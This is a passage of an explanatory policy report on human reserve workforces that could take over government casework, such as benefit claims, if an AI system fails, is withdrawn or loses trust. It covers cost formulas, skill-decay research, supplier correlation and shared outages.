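# Reserve workforces as a human fallback for AI-run government functions

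## What a reserve workforce is and what taking over from AI would demand

A reserve workforce consists of people who do not do a job day to day but have agreed to do it on request, or whom a government can order to do it. The best-known examples are military, but governments also keep civilian reserves for floods, epidemics and other sudden rises in demand. As public offices hand more of their work to artificial intelligence, such a reserve might also take the work back if the AI has to stop.

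Suppose a benefits office automates its claims work, using software that reads the applications, gathers the evidence, decides, and writes the letters. Over the next year the caseworkers retire, move to other posts or take redundancy. Two years later the agency has to switch the system off and return the work to human staff, which is called a handback. Applications keep arriving, some from people with no other income, but none of the staff have decided a claim recently. The agency could recruit and train from nothing, which is slow. It could have kept a full shadow staff all along, but that would have given up most of the saving. A reserve is an option between these two. Its standing cost, the yearly cost of training days, administration and retainers while it is not in use, should be well below a full payroll. In exchange, it has to provide competent people when the agency makes a call-up,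 which means bringing reservists into active work.

### Where governments stood in 2026

In October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut an estimated 25,000 full-time jobs in central government over several years, saving €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Police and defence are exempt. *Dutch government jobs* (Stan 2026) reported that the cabinet would not set out its goals and savings plans for AI until the first quarter of 2027, so nobody can yet match the lost jobs to particular software. *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (Darroch 2026) reported that the tax office and the employment benefits agency UWV, both already under strain, are unlikely to escape the cuts. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary in charge, conceded that efficiency would not make up for all the cuts and that government would have to do some things less or not at all, so AI will not do all of the 25,000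 jobs. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, pointed out in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) that more hiring had followed earlier Dutch cuts. That record suggests that the default fallback is ordinary recruitment, which a reserve would have to improve on.

In the same month, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, put the staffing problem more bluntly. He called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources, and he wanted tools that would "do the work, and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was speaking at a conference, largely about network security, and his conditions were minimal privileges for agents, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring. These controls limit the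 damage an agent can do, but they don't supply people who could do its job.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which decides disability claims from former service members, has promised the opposite course. In July, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reported this promise, which officials made at a House subcommittee hearing. Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, told the subcommittee that a trained employee, not AI, decides every disability claim. Representative Nikki Budzinski replied that the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that software could not make up for them, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

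These cases differ in whether AI assists staff or does the work itself. AI assists when a member of staff still decides each case, perhaps with a machine-made summary. AI does the work when cases run from application to decision without anyone handling them, and staff see reports or exceptions at most. The VA describes the first arrangement. The United Arab Emirates is aiming at something closer to the second. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) described a plan to move half of government operations to AI agents within two years. If the AI fails in the first kind of office, staff can still decide cases, but more slowly. The second kind has no staff already deciding cases who could carry on. An office can also move from the first arrangement to the second without anyone choosing it. If the number of examiners falls while the number of claims does not, each examiner has less time per file,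 and at some point examiners only sign off on what the AI produces.

### Five ways to keep people in reserve

The possible models differ in who the members are, what they do between call-ups, who pays them, and whether anyone can make them come.

| Model | Members | Between call-ups | Who pays | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military-style reserve | Part-time service members, and former full-timers who still owe service | Civilian life, with regular drill or none depending on category | The armed service, for training and active duty | Yes, by law |
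| Civilian reserve corps | Outsiders who sign up for a kind of work | Their own jobs, with some training | The agency, mostly for training and deployment | Usually none |
| Rehired retirees | Former employees of the office | Retirement, normally without practice | The pension fund throughout; the agency on return | Usually none for civilians |
| Rotational assignment | Current employees who know the work | Another post, with scheduled spells back in the old one | Their employer, all year | Yes, as part of the job |
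| Surge pool | Current employees of other offices | Their ordinary jobs | Usually the home agency | Mostly volunteers |

The military model is the most developed, and the American version has several grades of readiness. Members of the Selected Reserve generally train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Personnel Issues* (2026). They earn a day's basic pay for each four-hour weekend session, so a typical year of 38 training days earns them 62 days' pay. Reserve units also employ full-time staff to organise and train them, which adds to the standing cost. The Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) is a grade below and consists mainly of people who have finished their training or a period of service but still have time left on their service obligation. They generally do no regular training, but the government can order them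 back to duty.

Another American category, the Standby Reserve, includes people who hold key civilian jobs. The government can call them up involuntarily only in a full mobilisation, because doing so would leave those jobs unfilled. Any reserve made up of working people has this problem, and it is especially serious for a civil service that has just cut staff.

Like a military reserve, a civilian reserve corps has members who have signed up and been partly trained, but it lacks most of the legal power to make them serve. For claims work, the natural recruits would be people who handle similar files elsewhere, such as in insurance or law, and former caseworkers who now work for other employers. Retirees need less explanation of the job. They also cost very little to keep in reserve, because the agency need do little more between call-ups than maintain a list of names and addresses, but that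 leaves them without practice. The US can order members of its Retired Reserve to active duty in a full mobilisation, but civilian agencies do not normally have this power over their pensioners.

Rotational assignment is the only model with built-in practice on real cases, as opposed to courses or simulations. It requires the automated office to keep a share of its cases from the AI so that people can decide them. An agency could combine rotation with any of the other models, since it can both form a reserve and keep its members in practice.

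Australia runs the clearest example of a surge pool, a list of current employees whom agencies can lend for weeks or months. The Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Surge Reserve* explains that members register and the organisers seek their managers' agreement before releasing them. Past tasks include payment processing, contact tracing and general administration. In January 2022 the commission activated the pool for Services Australia, the agency that pays most welfare benefits, and the reservists' home agencies kept paying their usual wage, according to Graham (2022), in *APS ‘reservists’ set to assist Services Australia with spike in demand*. The scheme is voluntary, but an employer can put heavy pressure on staff in an emergency. The Canberra Times' *Public servants warned to take redeployment or disciplinary action* reported that in 2020 the commission told staff who refused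 redeployment to take leave or face discipline. A more serious limit for taking over from AI is that the organisers look for quick learners with general skills, and warn them that they may have to learn something quite unlike their normal work. That is enough preparation for answering phones but not much for deciding a contested disability claim.

### What the reserve would have to do

To take over from AI, a reserve workforce must put enough people in place within a set time. They must know the current rules, have system access and the legal authority to make decisions, and be able to work without the AI. If any of these is missing, the reserve can't take over.

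The headcount before automation is an uncertain guide to how many people are enough, because claimants use AI too. The Straits Times article on the Dutch plan describes research by Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues, who documented 84 cases in 11 countries of "agentic flooding", their term for an AI-driven surge in complaints, court claims and other requests to government. After a handback, the public would still have AI but the office would not, so the returning staff could face more claims, and longer ones, than the staff who left. How quickly they must arrive depends on how long claimants can wait, and a household living on a benefit cannot wait nearly as long as a firm expecting a grant.

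Reservists have to learn rule changes as well as remember the rules. The Dutch government has promised to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year. If it keeps that promise, a caseworker who came back after two years would find at least 1,000 changes across government. Only a few would affect any one benefit, but a caseworker who remembered the old version of those rules perfectly would then make wrong decisions. Keeping people up to date is hard even when they never leave. *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the office had previously found gaps in how the Department of Veterans Affairs managed training for its claims processors.

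Lack of access or authority can hold up a trained person for as long as ignorance would. The Australian Public Service Commission's *National Framework for Public Sector Surge Mobility* (2021) makes the host agency responsible for induction and network access, and splits responsibility for obtaining security clearances between the host and home agencies. Under the framework, governments should also consider whether borrowed staff will exercise statutory powers, and seek advice if so. The same applies to claims, because a decision by someone without the legal power to make it may not be valid. An agency can settle much of this in advance. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* already requires Australian agencies to keep a group of trained staff with suitable clearances for crises.

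Working without the AI is the condition with the least precedent in ordinary reserves, whose members normally join an organisation that is still running. Reservists replacing an AI would join one that had lost its usual way of working. In July 2026, about 80% of the VA's 600,000 pending claims were at the evidence-gathering stage, according to FedScoop. If software had taken over that stage entirely, people who could judge a finished file would be of limited use until somebody had rebuilt the tools for assembling one: the request letters, the checklists and the screens where people can enter decisions.

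### Three reasons to call them

The simplest reason to call up a reserve is an outage, in which the AI system fails and its operators expect to restore it. An outage comes without warning, and the need for cover may last hours or weeks. Most reserves would be too slow to help if it lasts only hours, and the sensible response then is to let a queue build up and have whoever is on site handle the urgent cases. Reservists become useful when the repair takes longer than claimants can wait.

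Withdrawal is different because the system may still be working well. A supplier ends the service, or a government forbids its use, as happened when US agencies had to give up Anthropic's model Claude in 2026. Notice can range from almost none to a contract's full termination period. The call-up lasts until the agency has bought, tested and connected a replacement, which is more likely to take months than days. The Dutch parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Buijsse* (Buijsse, 2025) urged the government to use AI for a smaller civil service while warning that AI infrastructure depends largely on non-European companies. If several agencies rely on the same supplier, they lose it on the same day. A surge pool fares worst in that case, because the offices that would lend staff are short themselves.

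The third trigger is loss of trust in the system's conduct. The system still runs, but officials, courts or the public no longer accept what it does. Warning signs may build up for months, and the agency may be able to choose when to shut it down. Hogan (2026) reports in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* that, according to VA employees, an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. The department's inspector general had found in April that 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. After findings like these, staff have to reopen old decisions while new claims come in, so the reserve has to be larger than the daily flow of claims would require. It also cannot use the suspect system's summaries to save time. It may have to stay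 for years, as the staff who corrected the errors of Canada's Phoenix pay system did. A call-up that long is hard to distinguish from rebuilding the department, and the reserve's main job may be to keep the service running and train new recruits.

### Whether the people on the list can do the job

A reserve delivers less than its list of names suggests, because some people will not come when called and others will no longer be able to do the work well. The show rate is the share of people on the list who report for work when called, so a list of 500 that yields 300 people has a show rate of 60%. Skill decay is the loss of trained skill or knowledge after a period without use, and its speed varies with the task and the length of the gap. Relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it the first time, which is the main argument for calling former caseworkers before people who have never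 done the job.

Someone who was once good at a job is current only if they have done enough recent practice to be allowed, or fit, to do it unsupervised. A pilot can hold a valid licence and still lack the recent landings needed to carry passengers. Claims offices seldom have such a formal rule, but they face the same problem. If 300 people report and only 100 are current, the office has 100 people who can decide cases on the first morning, and some of them will have to supervise the other 200 while they refresh their skills.

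No government has yet built and called up a reserve to take over work from AI, so the evidence comes from related subjects. Theorists have worked out how large a reserve should be when its use is rare and uncertain, psychologists have measured how skills fade, and licensed occupations have long experience with minimum-practice rules. The evidence also includes studies of American reservists ordered back to duty, audits of civilian pools, records of retirees who returned, and histories of automated systems that governments had to undo. Most of the people it covers went back to an institution that still did the work by hand. None of it directly tests whether a reserve could restart an office that had stopped doing the work by hand.

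## Theory: how many reservists are needed and what they cost

One formula gives the number of names a reserve needs on its list. Let W be the workload, counted in full-time posts, and f the fraction of it that the agency has to restore. Let s be the show rate and q the productivity of a returning reservist relative to a current worker. On average each name is worth s × q of a current worker, so the pool P must hold

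P = fW / (sq)

people. Suppose that deciding claims used to fill 1,000 posts and that 30% of the work cannot wait. If 60% of the reservists report, and they work half as fast as current staff, the agency needs 300 / (0.6 × 0.5) = 1,000 names to replace 300 posts.

If each reservist trains for 10 paid days a year, out of about 220 working days, a pool of 1,000 costs about 45 full salaries, compared with 300 for keeping 300 standing staff. These inputs are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to the show rate and productivity because they are multiplied together. With a show rate of 40% and a productivity of 25%, the pool grows to 3,000 people and the cost to about 136 salaries. The reservist figures cover only training pay. For the pool of 1,000, ten full-time organisers and a retainer of 2% of salary for each member would add another 30 salaries.

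Even at 136 salaries, the reserve costs less than half as much as standing staff, so finding reservists may be harder than paying them. The milder case already needs as many reservists as the office once had staff, so every former caseworker would have to join, or outsiders would have to fill the gaps. If only half of the former staff sign up, those 500 reservists would restore 15% of the work instead of 30%.

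More training could ease the shortage. Suppose that doubling training to 20 days a year raised productivity from 25% to 50%. The harsher case would then need 1,500 reservists instead of 3,000. The standing cost would be the same, but the agency would have fewer people to find, equip and pay in a call-up.

### The backlog before they arrive

The formula assumes that reservists are already at their desks. Before they can start, the agency has to contact them, give them system access and teach them the rule changes, while claims keep arriving. If this takes 20 working days, the urgent work alone builds up a backlog of 300 × 20 = 6,000 days of a current worker's time. A reserve that only matches the incoming urgent work never clears this backlog. To clear it within a further 60 working days, the agency needs the output of another 100 posts, which raises the pool from 1,000 to 1,333. In general,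 if mobilisation takes m days and the agency wants to clear the backlog in c days, it has to multiply the pool by 1 + m/c. If arranging accounts and clearances in advance cut mobilisation to 5 days, the agency would need a pool of 1,083, which is 250 fewer reservists.

The 70% of claims that can wait also pile up. Over a call-up of 120 working days, they come to 84,000 days of work, or about 380 years' work for one person. The restored AI could probably clear this backlog quickly after an outage, but not after a loss of trust in it. In that case, the agency would have to recruit, simplify the rules or let people wait much longer.

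### When a reserve pays for itself

Whether 45 salaries a year is good value depends on how often the agency would use the reserve and how much harm it would prevent. Let v be the value of having one post's urgent work done for a year, measured in salaries. It includes the hardship that claimants avoid, and any compensation or emergency contractors' fees that the agency avoids. Let L be the length of the call-up in years, counting only the time before ordinary recruits could have done the work instead, and let d be the fraction of a working year spent training. During a call-up, restoring one post costs 1/q salaries, because slower workers need more colleagues. The reserve breaks even when its yearly standing cost equals its expected net benefit, which happens at a yearly chance of a call-up of

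p = d / (sL(qv − 1)).

The size of the office cancels out. If qv is below 1, the reservists' pay exceeds the value of their work, so keeping them is not justified however often they are called up.

| For a six-month call-up | Milder assumptions | Harsher assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Show rate | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity | 50% | 25% |
| Names on the list | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| People who report | 600 | 1,200 |
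| Standing cost per year | 45 salaries | 136 salaries |
| Break-even yearly chance if v = 5 | 10% | 91% |
| Break-even yearly chance if v = 10 | 4% | 15% |

If a year of urgent work in one post is worth five salaries, a reserve would pay for itself with one call-up a decade on the milder assumptions, but would need one nearly every year on the harsher ones. Employing 300 permanent staff would be cheaper if the reserve were on duty for more than about 22 weeks a year on the milder assumptions, or about seven weeks on the harsher ones.

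No agency knows its own p with any confidence. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that an organisation can seldom tell from its own history how likely rare interruptions are or how long they last. Their paper, the closest formal treatment of a human reserve, models people who back up an automated error checker. As an alternative to cost-benefit reasoning, they suggest setting a minimum standard that the staff must meet in any interruption, however unlikely. An agency can apply such a standard without estimating p, although someone still has to decide how high to set it.

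A record of few shutdowns may also be misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Officials in that position will put up with a system they would otherwise switch off, so their agency would record few call-ups partly because it had no reservists to call.

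### Why good automation leaves a weak backup

The formula treats q as a fixed number, but q probably falls over time. The classic explanation comes from factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered plants where a computer runs the process while a human operator watches, ready to take over. Designers automate such work because they regard people as unreliable, then rely on those people when the computer fails.

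Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice on which this backup depends. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-expert operator who has since only monitored the process may now be a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and operators acquire it by acting and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching alone does not provide. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not foreseen.

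Claims work leaves more time than flying an aircraft, so a caseworker can look up a rule or ask a colleague. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. Her points about knowledge apply more closely here, since caseworkers also learn from seeing which of their decisions stand and which fail on appeal. She described operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A reservist would need a similar feel for the caseload, such as knowing which files are half-finished and what the AI has already asked of each claimant. Reservists would also start out knowing less about the current work than Bainbridge's operators, who had at least been watching the process.

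Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that decides how much routine practice to pay for while its automated checker works. In normal running, the organisation caught 86.8% of errors with the weakest of three checkers and 99.3% with the strongest. But with the strongest checker, it paid for no routine practice. When that checker first failed, the organisation's people caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest checker. The gap shrank to 6 points after ten periods of rebuilding. These figures are model outputs, and the length of a period is arbitrary. The simulated organisation drops practice because human skill adds little while the checker is good, even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of its errors.

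An agency that budgets only by expected cost is therefore likely to cut practice as its AI improves. In the same simulation, requiring that people always be able to catch at least half of the errors added nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. An organisation can also compensate for weaker skills by having staff flag more cases. When staff with the strongest checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound cases, up from 5%, the share of errors they caught at the start of the failure rose from 21.5% to 50.6%. A claims office that did this would hold or refer more good applications, which would protect accuracy but slow decisions.

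The size of the risk depends on how often the AI fails, and a system that produces better output does not necessarily fail less often. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates capability, the quality of a system's work when it functions, from reliability, the chance that it functions at all. A new system that writes better decision letters but goes down as often as the old one does not change the need for a reserve. In the paper's model, keeping workers engaged lowers output today but preserves skill for later. Greater reliability makes a fallback less necessary, but it also changes how much workers learn, since they build skill best beside a system that mostly works and sometimes fails.

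*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), a working paper by the founder of a compliance consultancy, derives a starker version of Bainbridge's conclusion, in which the share of cases people must handle to keep their skill steady rises as the AI's failure rate falls. The result assumes that people learn only from failures. That seems too strong for claims work, where people also learn a good deal from ordinary files, but a reserve would stop seeing rare and difficult cases first.

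### A pool with no new members

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A reserve of former caseworkers has the same weakness. If a share r of the members leaves each year and nobody new has learned the job, the share left after t years is (1 − r)^t. With 10% leaving each year, a pool of 1,000 falls to 590 after five years and 349 after ten. To have 1,000 members after five years, the agency would have to start with 1,694.

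If forgetting also cuts the remaining members' productivity by 10% a year, the pool's output shrinks by 19% a year, and after five years a reserve built to replace 300 posts can replace about 105. The 10% is a round number, not one of the measured decay rates.

Retraining that starts after a call-up has begun does not help with decisions due before the training takes effect. In an example from Gan and Gan, an organisation loses 10% of its capability per period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at or above a required level of 1 until then, the organisation has to start at about 1.372, which is 1 divided by 0.9 three times. It can start lower if people are already in training, or if working without the AI itself restores skill, as it probably would in a claims office that gives its reservists real files.

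New members could offset the shrinkage, but they need somewhere to learn the work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices pick up skills that are hard to write down by working alongside experts. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can reduce later growth if it moves novices away from the best experts, even when the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. This suggests that a reserve recruiting young members also needs experienced caseworkers who still decide some cases with them.

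It is less clear how bad it is to let a pool run down completely. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models human capability as growing with practice and decaying as people delegate to AI. Learning in the model depends on existing skill, so the paper describes a capability near zero as almost impossible to recover. But solving the equation for an office that has stopped using AI shows that recovery is slow but possible. Reaching half of full skill takes about four times as long from zero as from a quarter of full skill. The model is also only loosely fitted to data. Its forgetting rates for medicine, aviation and two other fields are each based on a single observed decline, and it treats the 38% of pilots who failed a simulator task as a 38% loss of skill. The simulations do favour regular practice, since requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability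 than the baseline. However, 10 training days would provide much less practice than that, as they are less than 5% of a working year.

### When every agency calls at once

Several agencies could share one pool of reservists. Suppose ten agencies each need 1,000 reservists in a call-up, and each has a 5% chance of a call-up in any year. If their systems fail independently, three or more agencies will need help in the same year in about 1% of years. A shared pool of 2,000 would therefore almost always be enough, and training it would cost about 91 salaries a year, compared with 455 for ten separate pools. If all ten agencies run on the same AI system, each still has a 5% chance of a call-up, but they all need help at the same time, and the shared pool covers only a fifth of the 10,000 reservists they need.

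The underlying result comes from inventory theory. In *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, Eppen (1979) derived how the cost of stocking several locations depends on the correlation between their demands. Markakis restates the result as savings from a central stock that scale with the square root of the number of locations when demands are independent. For ten equally variable locations, the safety margin in a central store is 3.2 times that of a single location if demands are independent, 7.4 times if their correlation is 0.5, and 10 times, with no saving, if they always move together. Eppen assumed demand that varies every day around an average, which poorly describes call-ups that may never come, but correlation also reduces the savings from pooling in that case, and does so more abruptly.

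Public services already share suppliers, so one failure can affect many of them at once. According to *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026), a global Microsoft outage in November 2026 lasted several days and locked British schools, hospitals, police forces and government agencies out of email, office software and the AI assistant Copilot. Some hospital staff went back to paper records, police forces asked people to report crimes by phone, and courts cancelled or delayed hearings. Departments that might have lent staff to a shared reserve had lost the same tools. A government therefore needs to know which agencies depend on which suppliers before it decides how large the reserve should be.

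### The case for a second AI supplier

The strongest argument against keeping any human reserve is that another AI would do the job better. An agency could connect a second supplier's system in advance, test it on past claims and send it a small share of live cases to keep it working. If the main system stopped, the second could take over within hours and handle all of the claims, whereas the reserve would handle only 30%. The agency could update both systems' rules on the same day, and would avoid the risk of reservists forgetting the rules, retiring or declining to report. Reservists who were out of practice would also be slower and, if Gan and Gan's simulation is any guide, might at first miss most of the errors that an AI would catch. The second system would also be cheaper if the agency could keep it ready for less than the reserve's standing cost of 45 salaries a year. Gan and Gan accept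 the general point that an organisation may need only a small human reserve, or none, when another source of checking remains good enough.

For outages the argument is largely right. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed its initial routing error in about half an hour and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. The overlap shows that two suppliers can be down together, but no human reserve could have assembled in that time either. Grok's owner said the failure at its Memphis computing centre also affected partners who use it, so an agency can reduce the risk by choosing suppliers that do not share data centres.

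A second AI does not help when the fault lies in the agency's own systems. In late November 2026 a cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (CBS News, *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline*, 2026). Claimants were locked out of their online accounts for at least four days, and the government moved 600 civil servants onto the phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). A different AI model would not have reopened the accounts. The 600 could presumably do little about them either, but they could talk to claimants, which needs far less skill than deciding a claim.

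A second supplier also helps if a government loses access to the first, as long as the same decision can't cut off both. US agencies that had to give up Claude could turn to other American companies. A European government that lost access to all American AI would need a supplier under a different jurisdiction, or a model it can run on its own computers.

The argument is weaker against a fault that several suppliers share. Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. According to *Probably not*, a set of University of Washington teaching notes, they found that similar errors often arise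 in separately written versions. Extra versions may still help, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had built them. The models are now old, and exam questions differ from benefit claims. But if the main system misreads a certain kind of medical evidence, the agency cannot assume that a rival reads it correctly.

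Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement is a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors would also be correlated on such questions, since an unexpected event surprises everyone at once. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one includes. An agency can avoid most of this dispute by running both systems on the same past claims, for which people have established the correct decisions, and counting the errors both systems share.

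A second supplier is least able to help when the trigger is a loss of trust. If officials distrust one product because of a particular defect, another product may satisfy them, and it could recheck thousands of old decisions far faster than people could. But it would tend to miss mistakes that it also makes. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. People skilled in the work would still have to check a sample. A second supplier would not help if a court ruled that a person must decide, or if the public no longer accepted decisions by any AI.

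Some writers give this last case more weight than its frequency would suggest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a state which no longer needs people to run its core functions may become less responsive to them, much as states that live on oil revenue can neglect taxpayers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to exercise it, and calls the eventual loss irreversible. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither paper measures the effect in a real agency. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that a government that can switch between AI suppliers but cannot do without AI will bargain with them from a weaker position.

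Adding a second supplier makes human call-ups rarer but not smaller. When both systems are unusable, 30% of claims still cannot wait, and the agency still needs 1,000 people on its reserve list. If the second supplier cuts the yearly chance of a six-month call-up from 10% to 2%, a reserve on the milder assumptions pays for itself only if a year of urgent work in one post is worth about 17 salaries, up from 5. The remaining call-ups would mostly follow shared faults and losses of trust, which take longer to fix. If reservists covered the work for a full year before recruits were ready, the break-even value would fall to just under 10 salaries.

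## Experiments on skill loss through disuse and through reliance on AI

Psychologists have studied the loss of unused skills for more than a century, usually by training people on a task and testing them again after a period without practice. The largest summary of this work, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, such as resuscitating a patient, flying an aircraft or typing. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use. Speed fell by 0.06 a month, as did scores combining speed and accuracy.

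A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose newly trained people average 80 points on a test and about two-thirds of them score between 70 and 90. One standard deviation is then 10 points, so accuracy falls by 0.8 points a month. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the review, found that training raised accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations, so untrained people would score about 65. Tatel also estimated that accuracy drops by a quarter of a standard deviation, or 2.5 points, almost immediately after training. With both losses included, the average is about 73 after six months, which means half of the 15-point gain is gone, and about 68 after a year.

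| Months without use | Accuracy gain left | Speed gain left | Mixed gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 9 | 36% | 62% | 54% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |

These are Tatel's figures. In the published review, the halfway points are about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

On the example test, someone who loses half of the training gain scores 73 instead of 80. That doesn't make them half as productive, so the table doesn't give the productivity figure needed in the formula for the size of a reserve. Even a small fall can matter a great deal if there is a pass mark. If the agency requires 75, the average person passes after training and fails six months later. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying in it.

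The figures for long gaps are also less certain than the table suggests. Nearly half of the gaps in Tatel's main analysis lasted a week or less, so the twelve-month row depends on a straight line fitted through rather few long studies. Extending that line another three months would predict the loss of nearly all of the accuracy gain, which is hard to believe for someone who decided claims for twenty years. Results also varied a great deal between studies. Together, the length of the gap and whether the task came from a laboratory or from real life explained only about 18% of the variation in accuracy results beyond what chance could explain. An agency should use these averages to set a first schedule, then adjust it after testing its own people.

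### How often a reservist should practise

For claims work, the accuracy column matters most, because a wrong decision can deprive a claimant of the benefit, while a slow one delays it by some days. Reservists would need a refresher about every six months to keep at least half of the training gain, or every three months to keep two-thirds.

The earlier cost calculation allowed for ten paid training days a year, and how the agency spaces them affects how much skill reservists retain. If reservists do all ten in one block, they have only a fifth of their accuracy gain left just before the next one. Because a call-up could come at any time, the average over the year matters too. If each block fully restores the skill, reservists retain on average about 52% of the gain with one block a year, 68% with two and 75% with four. Monthly sessions would add only about five more points, and each would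 last less than a day, which may be too short to restore much. Four sessions of two and a half days look like a sensible starting point.

Smaller amounts of practice also seem to help. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly in studies where people could occasionally perform the task during the gap, even if only in an earlier test, but found no such benefit for speed. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. An agency has to test its reservists anyway to know who is current, and those tests may also slow forgetting.

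How much people practised before they left also matters. Psychologists call practice beyond the required standard overlearning. In one meta-analysis that Tatel reviews, it improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate effect. A later one could not confirm this, largely because 87% of its studies didn't report how far people had overlearned. Tatel suspects that the benefit really comes from practising until the task is almost automatic, which few trainees ever do. Long-serving caseworkers have probably done so for ordinary claims, so their routine skills may fade more slowly than the table suggests. This is a reason to recruit them ahead of people who left soon after initial training.

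### Getting a skill back

Some of the earliest experiments measured relearning. In one, published in 1906, a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Like the subjects of similar studies, he had lost some of the skill but recovered it in less time than he had taken to learn it.

*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 81 students, in 27 teams of three, trained on a simulated oil-rig rescue. The students sometimes played alone, controlling the rig workers, helicopters and boats together, and sometimes as a team, with one role each. They trained for five hours over two days and returned an average of 73 days later for a two-hour session. The average solo score had fallen from 141 to 86 out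 of a possible 600, and the average team score from 279 to 211. By the third round of that session, both averages had passed their old levels, reaching 162 and 299.

The order of play also affected team scores. Teams whose members played a ten-minute round alone before the first team round scored 35 points less than at the end of training, while teams that started together scored 93 points less. Solo scores fell by about 54 points in either order. The likely reason is that a solo player handles every role and so goes through the whole task again, while a team member goes through only a third of it.

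This result is useful but tentative, because Arthur and colleagues had not set out to look for it and only ten teams started together. The solo round also came after the gap, so the experiment does not show that practising alone during the gap would protect a team. The players were undergraduates who, unlike former colleagues, had no contact with each other outside the laboratory. Even so, an agency could copy the idea at almost no cost by having each returning reservist decide a few complete files alone before joining a team that splits claims into stages.

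Quick relearning makes a reserve much more useful in a long call-up than in a short one, because a week of relearning takes up about 4% of a six-month call-up but all of a one-week outage. Relearning also depends on feedback. The rescue simulation showed players their score during play, whereas a caseworker may wait months to hear that a tribunal has overturned a decision. Reservists should therefore start on closed files whose correct outcome is already known, including some that were first decided wrongly.

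Relearning can also make a reserve look readier than it is. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) describes an experiment in which 150 people learned four tasks, including an air traffic control simulation, and returned a month later. How much they appeared to have forgotten depended on how the researchers measured it, partly because people relearn during the test. An agency will overestimate how a reservist would do on the first morning of a call-up if it averages their results over a whole refresher day instead of looking at the first few files.

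### How far the figures carry over to casework

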